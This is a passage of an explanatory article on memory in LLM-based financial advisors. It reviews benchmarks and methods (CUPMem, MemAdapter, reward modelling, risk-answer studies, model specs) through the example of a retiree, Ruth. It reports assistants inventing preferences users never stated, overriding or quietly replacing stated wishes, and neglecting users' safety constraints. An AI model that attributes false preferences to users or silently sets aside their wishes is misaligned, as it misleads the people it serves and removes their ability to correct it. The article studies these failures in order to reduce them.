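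After each conversation, CUPMem extracts statements about the user's present situation and files each one under a heading such as health, location or stable preferences. It then looks for older entries that each new one might affect, including entries under other headings. If the user mentions a broken leg, it files the injury under health and checks its existing entries about transport.

CUPMem uses a language model to decide whether each old memory entry still holds. It keeps outdated entries but marks them as stale, so that the advisor can't treat them as current. Sometimes new information shows that an old entry is unsafe to use but not what should replace it. If the user breaks a leg, for example, they probably aren't cycling to work, but they could be taking the bus or staying home. CUPMem then marks their current way of commuting as unknown. It checks the assumptions in each new request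 against these marks.

The system used GPT-4o mini throughout, and raised that model's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gains varied greatly by type of question:

| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no memory system | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |

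CUPMem did worst on ordinary requests, which most resemble requests for advice. A stronger model without a memory system did much better on them. Marking an entry as stale evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will account for the change when planning.

CUPMem scores high on loaded questions, where the benchmark rewards a system for rejecting something the request takes for granted. But if CUPMem had wrongly marked a preference as stale, the same mechanism could make an advisor contradict a user who was right. Chao and colleagues warn that incorrect updates may overrule valid preferences.

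CUPMem is also expensive, at about $0.37 for each test history of roughly 150,000 tokens, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It relies on a fixed list of headings, which limits the kinds of information it can handle. STALE contains only implicit changes, so the results don't show how well CUPMem handles a user who says outright that a preference has changed. That case should be easier, but it matters most for preference hallucination.

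### Grouping notes by area of life

Many assistants give the model its notes about a user as one long list, with medical conditions next to taste in music. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler change. They had a model sort the notes under headings such as health, finance and housing, without changing the notes themselves. In the best version, the model could add its own headings, such as travel, if several notes needed one.

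They tested seven models on PersistBench, which has 200 requests where notes from one area of life could wrongly affect an answer about another, and 100 where a note should help. Hannoon and colleagues also tried an instruction to ignore memories unless the task clearly needed them, and a search that left out any note below a set level of similarity to the request. These are average failure rates, so lower is better:

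| How the model received the notes | Used a note from an unrelated area | Failed to use a helpful note |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Grouped under headings | about 47% | 20.7% |
| One list, with a restrictive instruction | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Grouped, with a restrictive instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Only notes similar to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Grouping reduced misuse modestly without making the models ignore useful notes. Sorting the notes for all 500 cases in the benchmark cost a few dollars at most. The restrictive instruction reduced misuse much more, but it made the models ignore helpful notes more often. The similarity search reduced misuse slightly further by leaving out most of the notes the models needed, so its low figure in the first column is misleading on its own.

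All this concerns over-personalization. Headings would help if Ruth asked the bank's chatbot about a birthday present and it started talking about dividends. They wouldn't help it choose between her old wish for growth and her new wish for income, because both belong under finance. PersistBench also has questions where a user's stored beliefs can lead the model to agree with something false. Models failed about 96% of these questions with a plain list and about 95% with headings.

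### Recording who said what, and when

An advisor choosing between two notes on the same subject needs to know where each came from and whether it is still current. For each new piece of information, CUPMem records the time, the supporting evidence, and whether the user said it directly or the system inferred it. Chao and colleagues report results for the system as a whole, which don't show how much separating stated from inferred information contributed.

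The model that writes the mark can get it wrong. The assistant that told a user "You mentioned" a liking for auditory repetition would presumably have marked that invented preference as stated. A simple safeguard is to keep the user's exact words with every entry marked as stated. Ordinary software can then check that the words appear in the conversation, but not that they support the entry.

Inferred preferences need evidence too. *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping recommender that reads a customer's past reviews and writes short claims such as "prefers comfort", each citing the reviews that support it. During training, the researchers hide a cited review and measure how much less likely the model becomes to make the claim. If hiding a comparable uncited review has as much effect, the claim doesn't depend specifically on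 the review it cites. A second step recommends a product using only the claims and the cited reviews, so the model can't use the rest of the customer's history.

The method improved recommendations by up to 7.45% over the best competing systems. Hou and colleagues tested it on product reviews, where nobody contradicts the system. Their results therefore show that a recommender can base its guesses on evidence without becoming less accurate, but not that doing so stops it from overriding what a user says in conversation.

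Ruth's file shows how these records could work together. In 2023, the bank stored "saving for retirement, wants growth, reinvests dividends" as a single note. It would be better to split it, because her new request for income affects the parts differently. The entries should change as follows:

| Entry | Source | Date | Status before | Status after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants growth while saving for retirement | Stated: "I'm saving for retirement and want growth" | March 2023 | Current | Replaced |
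| Reinvests dividends | Inferred from her account settings | March 2023 | Current | Unknown |
| No tobacco companies | Stated: "Nothing in tobacco, please" | March 2023 | Current | Current |
| Wants income, has retired | Stated: "I've retired, so from now on I want funds that pay me an income" | December 2026 | None | Current |

The first entry stays in the file as a record of what Ruth used to want, but it should no longer influence recommendations. She hasn't mentioned reinvesting. Someone who wants an income probably wants the dividends paid out, but that is an inference, so the system marks the reinvestment entry as unknown. Her objection to tobacco is unrelated to retirement, so it stays unchanged. A system that ranked newer notes above older ones might wrongly drop it.

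The advisor's next reply should reflect all four entries. It might say, "The income fund fits what you've just told me, and it holds no tobacco companies. Would you like the payments to go to your bank account?" If Ruth says yes, the system can replace the unknown entry with her stated preference.

A correction can also concern something the advisor inferred and Ruth never said. If the advisor calls her cautious and she objects, the system should keep the entry but mark it "rejected by user", with an instruction not to infer it again unless Ruth brings it up. If the entry were deleted, the system might draw the same conclusion from her next conversation.

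Better record-keeping can't always correct a note in time. According to Hannoon and colleagues, ChatGPT may extract memories after a conversation and Claude at the end of a session. In such a system, Ruth's old note would still be in the context and marked as current when the advisor replied to her correction. The model would have to recognize on its own that her message superseded the note.

### Working out what each memory should affect

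MemAdapter acts after the system has retrieved its notes but before the user sees a reply. Ning and colleagues argue that even accurate, relevant notes can mislead a model, so filtering out bad ones isn't enough. In a small test, adding only accurate, relevant notes reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%.

The method has three steps. First, the model imagines requests in which a note might come up, and records what the note could and couldn't support in each. For example, Ruth's note about growth could explain why she chose a fund in 2023, but it couldn't justify recommending a fund to her nephew. Second, the model looks at the actual request and the available evidence, and writes an instruction for each note. For the growth note, the instruction might be to use it only as history, because Ruth has since asked for income. Third, the model writes its reply and a private record of what supports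 each part, then checks that record before sending the reply.

Ning and colleagues tested MemAdapter on MemSyco-Bench, the benchmark in which some users change their preferences. Another of its tasks measures whether the model uses a memory when it should. The results with plain retrieval show both the main benefit and the main risk:

| Model | Followed the current preference, without MemAdapter | Followed the current preference, with MemAdapter | Used a relevant memory well, without MemAdapter | Used a relevant memory well, with MemAdapter |
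|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6% | 90.6% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.3% | 95.4% | 49.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.7% | 94.3% | 75.7% | 70.7% |

The two weaker models improved on both tasks, but GPT-5.6-sol became worse at using memories it should have used. Its score dropped nine percentage points with the memory system A-Mem and about four with Mem0, though it rose slightly with the other two systems. An operator with a strong model would therefore get fewer outdated recommendations, but the recommendations would be somewhat more generic. For an investment advisor that is probably better, since following a goal the client has given up is usually worse than forgetting a detail.

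Some of the results look too good. Xiang and colleagues found that LightMem retrieved only the old preference in 71% of cases where the user had changed their mind. MemAdapter works with whatever the system has retrieved, so it shouldn't be able to recover a missing preference. Yet Qwen3-8B with LightMem and MemAdapter followed the current preference 90% of the time. The two studies may have set up LightMem differently, or the test cases may contain other clues to the right answer. The A-Mem results, where MemAdapter raised Qwen3-8B from 24% to 90%, are easier to trust because A-Mem had retrieved both the old and current preferences in nearly every case.

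Much of MemAdapter's benefit seems to come from making the model reflect on its memories. Ning and colleagues compared it with a version that also used three calls to the model but asked it only to reflect, not to imagine other requests. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and plain retrieval, reflection alone raised the share of replies that followed the current preference from 78.3% to 90.0%, about two thirds of MemAdapter's gain. That fits the earlier finding that models misused preferences less when they used a separate call to decide which ones applied. An operator could try simple reflection first and add the more elaborate procedure only if it helps.

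Either version makes the user wait for extra calls to the model. The benchmark tests each request separately, so it can't show whether an advisor would keep following the new preference through the rest of a long conversation.

### Learning from people's judgments

Training could change the habits that prompting has to correct in every reply. PrefEval's fine-tuning taught a model to apply stated preferences, but every example contained a preference that the reply should follow, so the training didn't cover when to leave a preference out, which an advisor also has to learn.

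*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a model that predicts which reply a person will prefer, built from participants' choices between replies with and without memories. The model could provide a training signal, but nobody has yet used it to train an assistant, so its effect on advice is unknown.

To build the predictor, a language model first proposed features that might explain people's choices, such as length or whether a reply assumed too much about the user. In the version the study describes, this produced 12 features. The predictor then combines them as follows:

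*p* = σ(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₂*x*₁₂)

Here *p* is the probability that the participant prefers the reply with memories. Each *x* is a score for the two replies or their memories on one feature, each *w* is the weight of that feature, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights so that the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

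The predictor chose correctly in 72.8% of the 291 comparisons where participants had a strong preference. Always choosing the reply without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time, and the best LLM judge scored 59.6%. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and chose the same side in only 73.9% of those where they had originally felt strongly, so there may be little room for improvement.

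The weights are less encouraging, because the number of headings mattered most and relative length came second. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in headings between the two replies multiplied the odds of preferring the reply with memories by about 1.9. An increase of one standard deviation in unwarranted assumptions reduced those odds by only about 18%. A chatbot trained to maximize this score might therefore learn to write long replies with many headings before it learned to stop making unwarranted assumptions about its users.

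The three memory features also miss the kind of error that would hurt Ruth. They measure whether the memories are relevant to the request, whether the memories justify the reply's assumptions, and whether the reply assumes more than the request establishes. Her 2023 note is clearly relevant to a question about funds, and it does justify assuming she wants growth. Only the third feature might count against a reply that relied on the note, and it has the smallest weight of the three. To protect stated preferences, the predictor would need a feature that compares each memory with what the user has said since.

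## Should an advisor always follow what the user said?

An advisor should not always follow what the user said, because people sometimes ask for things that don't suit their circumstances, and financial regulators expect an advisor to check for this. But going beyond what the user said is risky when the advisor is an LLM, because LLMs have a poor record of guessing what people want.

Evidence from investment advice shows both dangers. Models rely so heavily on a client's answer to one question about risk that they neglect much of the other information they have. Yet when the prompt casts doubt on that answer, they move cautious clients toward a generic portfolio that those clients have already ruled out.

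### What a user can be wrong about

A user's statement may not express what they want. The investor in the 2025 financial study, for example, probably didn't realize that two of their wishes conflicted. Users can also misjudge themselves. Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo's *One Size Fits None* cites earlier research in which investors overstated their risk tolerance while markets were rising and understated it after losses.

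Even an accurate statement may cover only part of what matters. Ross and Lo distinguish a client's willingness to take risk from the capacity to bear it, which depends on things like income, savings and how soon the client will need the money. Suppose Ruth tells the bank's chatbot that she'd happily take big risks for a higher income. That shows she is willing, but if the $20,000 is all she has and she must pay for a new roof in the spring, her capacity is low.

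The main argument against overriding the user is autonomy. Ruth knows best whether she would rather have money to spend now or more of it later. An advisor that overrides her on that question makes a decision that belongs to her, even if she ends up richer.

The advisor's guess may also be worse than the statement it replaces. On MirageBench, over a third of each model's claims about a user went beyond the evidence. A model's default idea of an investor isn't neutral either. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models from 2024 fill in a broker's questionnaire 100 times each, telling them only to answer as an individual investor. GPT-4o's risk score averaged about 25, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B averaged about 20. The models scored around 10 when told to be risk-averse and between 34 and 39 when told to be risk-seeking. If an advisor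 replaced Ruth's statement with its own default, her risk profile would partly depend on which model her bank had chosen.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate what people want from what they believe. The chatbot may well be more accurate than Ruth about whether a fund pays an income or how far its price could fall, but not about whether she wants an income. The difficult cases are statements that combine the two, such as "I'm comfortable with high risk" from someone who has never lost money.

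### Relying on one answer

Ross and Lo tested whether models use a client's whole situation. They generated 1,000 invented clients whose characteristics varied almost independently, with ages from 25 to 75 and incomes from $15,000 to $920,000. Four GPT models then built each client a portfolio from the same 20 products, which included savings accounts, bonds, stock funds and a college savings plan.

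There is no agreed correct portfolio for any of these clients, so Ross and Lo measured which facts the recommendations depended on. They trained a simple statistical model to predict, from a client's profile, how much the LLM would put into each type of investment. They then calculated each fact's percentage contribution to the predictions. For GPT-4o's allocations to stocks, the client's stated risk tolerance contributed 88%.

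To summarize the shares in one number, Ross and Lo square each one and add up the squares, which gives what they call feature concentration:

FC = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Suppose risk tolerance has a share of 0.88, and age and income have 0.06 each. The squares are 0.7744, 0.0036 and 0.0036, which add up to a concentration of about 0.78. GPT-4o had the same concentration for stocks. Three equal shares would give 0.33, the lowest possible value for three facts, and the value would be 1 if a single fact determined everything.

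Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight in most models. Their detailed results also include lower shares for the two larger GPT-5.4 models. The table gives the share for stocks and bonds, along with a measure of how similar different clients' portfolios were:

| Model | Weight of risk tolerance, stocks | With web search | Weight of risk tolerance, bonds | With web search | Similarity between clients | With web search |
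|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

These advisors had the opposite problem to preference hallucination, in that they followed one statement closely and neglected facts that should have qualified it. This doesn't contradict PrefEval, where models often overlooked what the user had said. Here the client's answer was in a short profile just above the list of products, and nothing else in the prompt competed with it.

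High concentration is sometimes appropriate. GPT-4o also had a high value, 0.70, for tax-advantaged accounts, because those allocations depended mostly on whether the client was saving for education. That category includes the college savings plan, so the dependence makes sense. For stocks, Ross and Lo cite an earlier study that found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance and described it as broadly appropriate. A good human advisor would presumably also give a self-described aggressive investor far more stocks than a conservative one.

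Income barely affected the allocations, which is better evidence of a problem. Two clients who gave the same risk answer would tend to get similar allocations even if one earned $15,000 and the other $920,000. A loss that the second client would hardly notice could leave the first unable to pay the rent.

### What web search added

In a second condition, Ross and Lo required the models to look up current interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions before giving advice. They made searching compulsory because the model searched for fewer than 1% of clients when they only offered or encouraged it.

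This is useful evidence on retrieved text because the material was about the markets, not the individual client. To see whether the material made advice more generic, Ross and Lo compared every pair of clients' portfolios using weighted Jaccard similarity. They add up the smaller of the two clients' allocations to each product, then divide by the sum of the larger ones. Identical portfolios score 1. If one client has 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and another has the reverse, the similarity is (40 + 40) / (60 + 60), or 0.67.

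With web search, the three GPT-5.4 models recommended more similar portfolios across clients, while GPT-4o's portfolios stayed about as varied as before. Ross and Lo suggest that the search results anchored recommendations to a common set of current products. One benefit of search was that all four models spread clients' money more widely.

Search instead worsened GPT-4o's explanations. Two LLM judges compared its explanations with and without search for 100 clients. They judged that the version without search fitted the client better 62% of the time, and the version with search 17%. In one case, a judge noted that the explanation shifted to safety and low risk although the client had an aggressive profile. For GPT-5.4, the judges usually saw no difference in fit, but when they did, they nearly always preferred the version with search.

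Context seems to have displaced the aggressive client's stated preference, but the evidence is a single remark by an LLM judge about an explanation, and Ross and Lo didn't count such cases. The portfolios themselves still depended heavily on stated risk tolerance after the search, so the text the models retrieved made advice less personal without generally overriding what clients had said.

### When the same person gives a different answer

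Heavy reliance on one answer matters more if the answer isn't stable. Bakshi and colleagues measured stability with the Survey of Consumer Finances, a US survey that interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. One question asked how much financial risk people were willing to take, with four answers from none to substantial. Among households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer in 2009.

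The researchers then described 800 of these households to seven models released by October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model advised every household twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. All other facts stayed at their 2007 values, so only the answer could explain a systematic difference in the advice.

The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The swings were largest for households under 40, averaging 20 points, compared with 10 points for those aged 60 and over.

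In a related test, the researchers paired each of 100 households with every possible answer on a scale from 0 to 10. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the households, whatever their age or wealth.

Advice should change if a person's attitude really has changed. How much it should change depends on how far a new answer reflects a new attitude, rather than the mood of the day. Bakshi and colleagues estimate this with a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

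λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's two answers, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income predict. The result, λ, is the weight an advisor should give to the part of an answer that those facts don't predict. With ρ = 0.47 and *R*² = 0.21, λ is about 0.33. Suppose someone's circumstances suggest level 2 on the four-level scale, and they answer 3. The best estimate of their true attitude is then about 2.33, so an advisor should adjust its advice only about a third as much as it would if it were certain that their true level was 3.

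By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. That conclusion is much less certain than the swings, because the formula treats every change of answer as noise. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews and must have changed some people's minds. If ρ, the reliability of the answers, were 0.8, considerably higher than estimated, the advice of six models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it should, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's would move by about the right amount.

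The obvious fix is to warn the model that a client's answer about risk is unreliable. With that warning, models gave clients who refused all risk 22% stocks instead of 4%. They compensated mainly by giving more weight to age, and they moved clients at both extremes toward the middle. The 22% might be a sensible correction for a client who had ticked the wrong box, but it overrode a clear refusal from one who meant it. Bakshi and colleagues point out that an advisor can't tell the two apart from one answer.

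An advisor can distinguish a mistaken answer from a real change by asking the client. In a scripted test, the researchers had the advisor ask about a changed answer before making its recommendation. If the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. If the client confirmed the change, the models followed it fully, whereas the warning had cut their response roughly in half. Real clients will often reply less clearly than the scripted ones, so these figures are a best case.

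### What suitability rules require

Financial regulators have long required human advisors to look beyond a client's stated wishes. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* is a rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms. It requires a firm to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer, and to make a diligent effort to find out the customer's circumstances. These include:

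- age, financial situation and needs, tax status and other investments
- investment objectives and risk tolerance
- investment experience
- how long the customer can invest, and how soon they may need cash
- anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation

The rule covers fewer recommendations than it used to because, as FINRA explains, it doesn't apply where Regulation Best Interest does. That regulation, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, requires brokers to act in the best interest of the ordinary retail customers they advise. In the EU, according to Bakshi and colleagues, official suitability guidelines require advisors to collect reliable information about clients and check that it is consistent.

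An advisor that chose Ruth's fund from her risk answer alone would ignore most of FINRA's list. Investment objectives are also on that list, so the advisor can't ignore her wish for income either. The duty to consider her whole situation can prevent a firm from recommending what she asked for, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to act as though she had asked for something else.

These duties fall on firms and the people who work for them, so how far they apply to a chatbot depends on who runs it. A brokerage that uses an LLM to advise customers is presumably still responsible for what the LLM recommends. The provider of a general-purpose assistant that answers the same question may have no such duty, although the user could be relying on the answer just as much.

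### Safety constraints and other people's wishes

The latest or most enthusiastic statement in a conversation isn't necessarily the one that deserves the most weight. *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models keep a user's safety in mind when someone else wants something dangerous to that user. In each conversation, the user first mentions a severe allergy, phobia, physical limitation or trauma and, after some trivia questions, asks about an activity that would put them at risk. For example, a user with severe trauma from a parachute failure asks about trying skydiving. In the harder versions, up to three other people love the activity or have always wanted to try it.

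A reply passed if it acknowledged the danger to this particular user and took it into account, even if it didn't advise against the activity. The ten models passed an average of 75.1% of the time when nobody else was involved. Adding one person with a conflicting wish lowered the average by 22.4 percentage points, and adding three lowered it to 43.2%. Adding three people with unrelated preferences lowered it much less, so the conflict mattered more than the extra text.

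An advisor that recommends skydiving here follows the user's latest words, which sound eager, instead of an earlier statement that matters far more. To protect the user, it only has to remember that statement and recognize that a partner's enthusiasm doesn't cancel it, so it doesn't have to guess at an unstated wish.

The models could usually take the user's constraints into account when told to. In a version of the test with two other people, Alberts and colleagues added a sentence to the request telling the model to consider the user's "personal risks, sensitivities and constraints". Six models passed 94.6% of the time on average with that sentence, compared with 47.8% without it. A general request to be helpful and harmless raised the average only to 51.5%. PrefEval's reminders had a similarly large effect in short conversations.

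These were older models, and Llama 3.1 405B both graded the replies and got the highest overall score, so the ranking may be unreliable. The test also doesn't count preference hallucinations. If an advisor wrote "since you both love skydiving", it would attribute the partner's wish to the user, but CURATe would record only that the advisor failed to account for the danger.

### Which inferences people accept

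It matters how users feel about an advisor going beyond what they say. The 18 ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues didn't object to inference as such. They rated most of the inferences about themselves as accurate, and their average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5.

Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, giving them an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 4.8 for inferences that were neither. Of the 166 inferences that participants considered accurate, there were 23 that they didn't think were useful for the system to know. One participant who mainly used ChatGPT for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

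The tool made some of its wrong inferences by treating a user's task as a description of the user. When one participant pasted in a job advertisement, the tool attributed a detail from it to the participant. It also inferred an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a course. Another participant, whose single request the tool had generalized into a habit, wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." An investment advisor could easily make the same mistake if a customer asked about growth funds on behalf of a relative.

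Participants also cared about how an inference was used. Their average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve later conversations, but 2.34 when an outside tool used it to act on their behalf. This is a reason for an advisor that can place trades to be more cautious than one that only makes suggestions.

The sample was small, and most participants were young and familiar with AI. The percentages don't describe typical inferences, because participants chose half of the inferences they rated and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. Users might also be less tolerant of an advisor that acted on such inferences without telling them.

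### What developers' rules say about unstated wishes

The developers of leading models publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and these allow for wishes that users haven't stated. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, but must remain faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want.

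That subsection addresses the situation where preference hallucination arises, but applying a rule to a case like Ruth's is harder than writing one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version broadly similar to the old one and criticizes many of its new examples for having obvious answers. Such examples give an advisor little help with difficult cases, including those where a user's latest request conflicts with years of stored preferences.

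An assistant can do harm by misreading a request, even when it and the user don't disagree about values. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. The user so obviously wants to keep the files that respecting this unstated wish hardly goes beyond the request.

OpenAI is more cautious about models acting on their own view of what would be good. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow applicable instructions, even when some people might disagree with the result, because the company values human autonomy. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

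Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its models, also distinguishes between the specific outcome a person wants from an interaction and the deeper goal behind it. An advisor needs that distinction to notice that a fund won't give Ruth what she is after. But the advisor usually has to infer the deeper goal, so it can get that goal wrong in the same ways as any other preference.

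### Disagreeing openly or replacing the preference

An advisor can disagree with a stated preference without replacing it. Suppose Ruth, who has mentioned the roof, asks to put the whole $20,000 into the fund with the highest income. The advisor could reply, "You asked for the highest income. I'd keep half of this in a savings account, because you need to pay for a roof in the spring and the fund could fall before then. If you'd still like to invest all of it, I can show you how."

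The advisor could also recommend the same split and write, "Since you'd rather keep your money safe, I suggest putting half in savings." This may be good advice, but Ruth never said she would rather keep her money safe, so the second reply is a preference hallucination. A third version might recommend the split and give no reason. That would be harder to detect, because the advisor would set aside her wish without making a claim she could recognize as false.

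In the open version, Ruth can correct the advisor. If she has already set aside money for the roof, she can say so, and the objection no longer applies. In the other two versions, she would have to work out for herself that the advisor had departed from what she asked for, and participants in the 2025 financial study apparently found that hard.

The record the system keeps afterward also matters. From the first conversation, it could accurately record that Ruth wants a high income and that the advisor suggested keeping half in savings. From the second, it might record that she is cautious, and that false preference would influence every later recommendation.

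OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the rules, describes much the same behavior. Models should try to understand the user's goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback when appropriate, without steering the user toward an agenda. An advisor that objected to everything would be exhausting, so it should object only when the user could suffer real harm or has misunderstood a fact.

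Open disagreement can still put pressure on people. Rahman and colleagues found that an AI could change investors' rankings by tailoring its arguments to who they were. The advisor should therefore base its objection on facts Ruth can check, such as the date of the roof repair and the fund's past losses, rather than on what careful retirees do. If the bank's legal duties prevent the advisor from recommending the fund, it can tell her so and still record that she asked for income.
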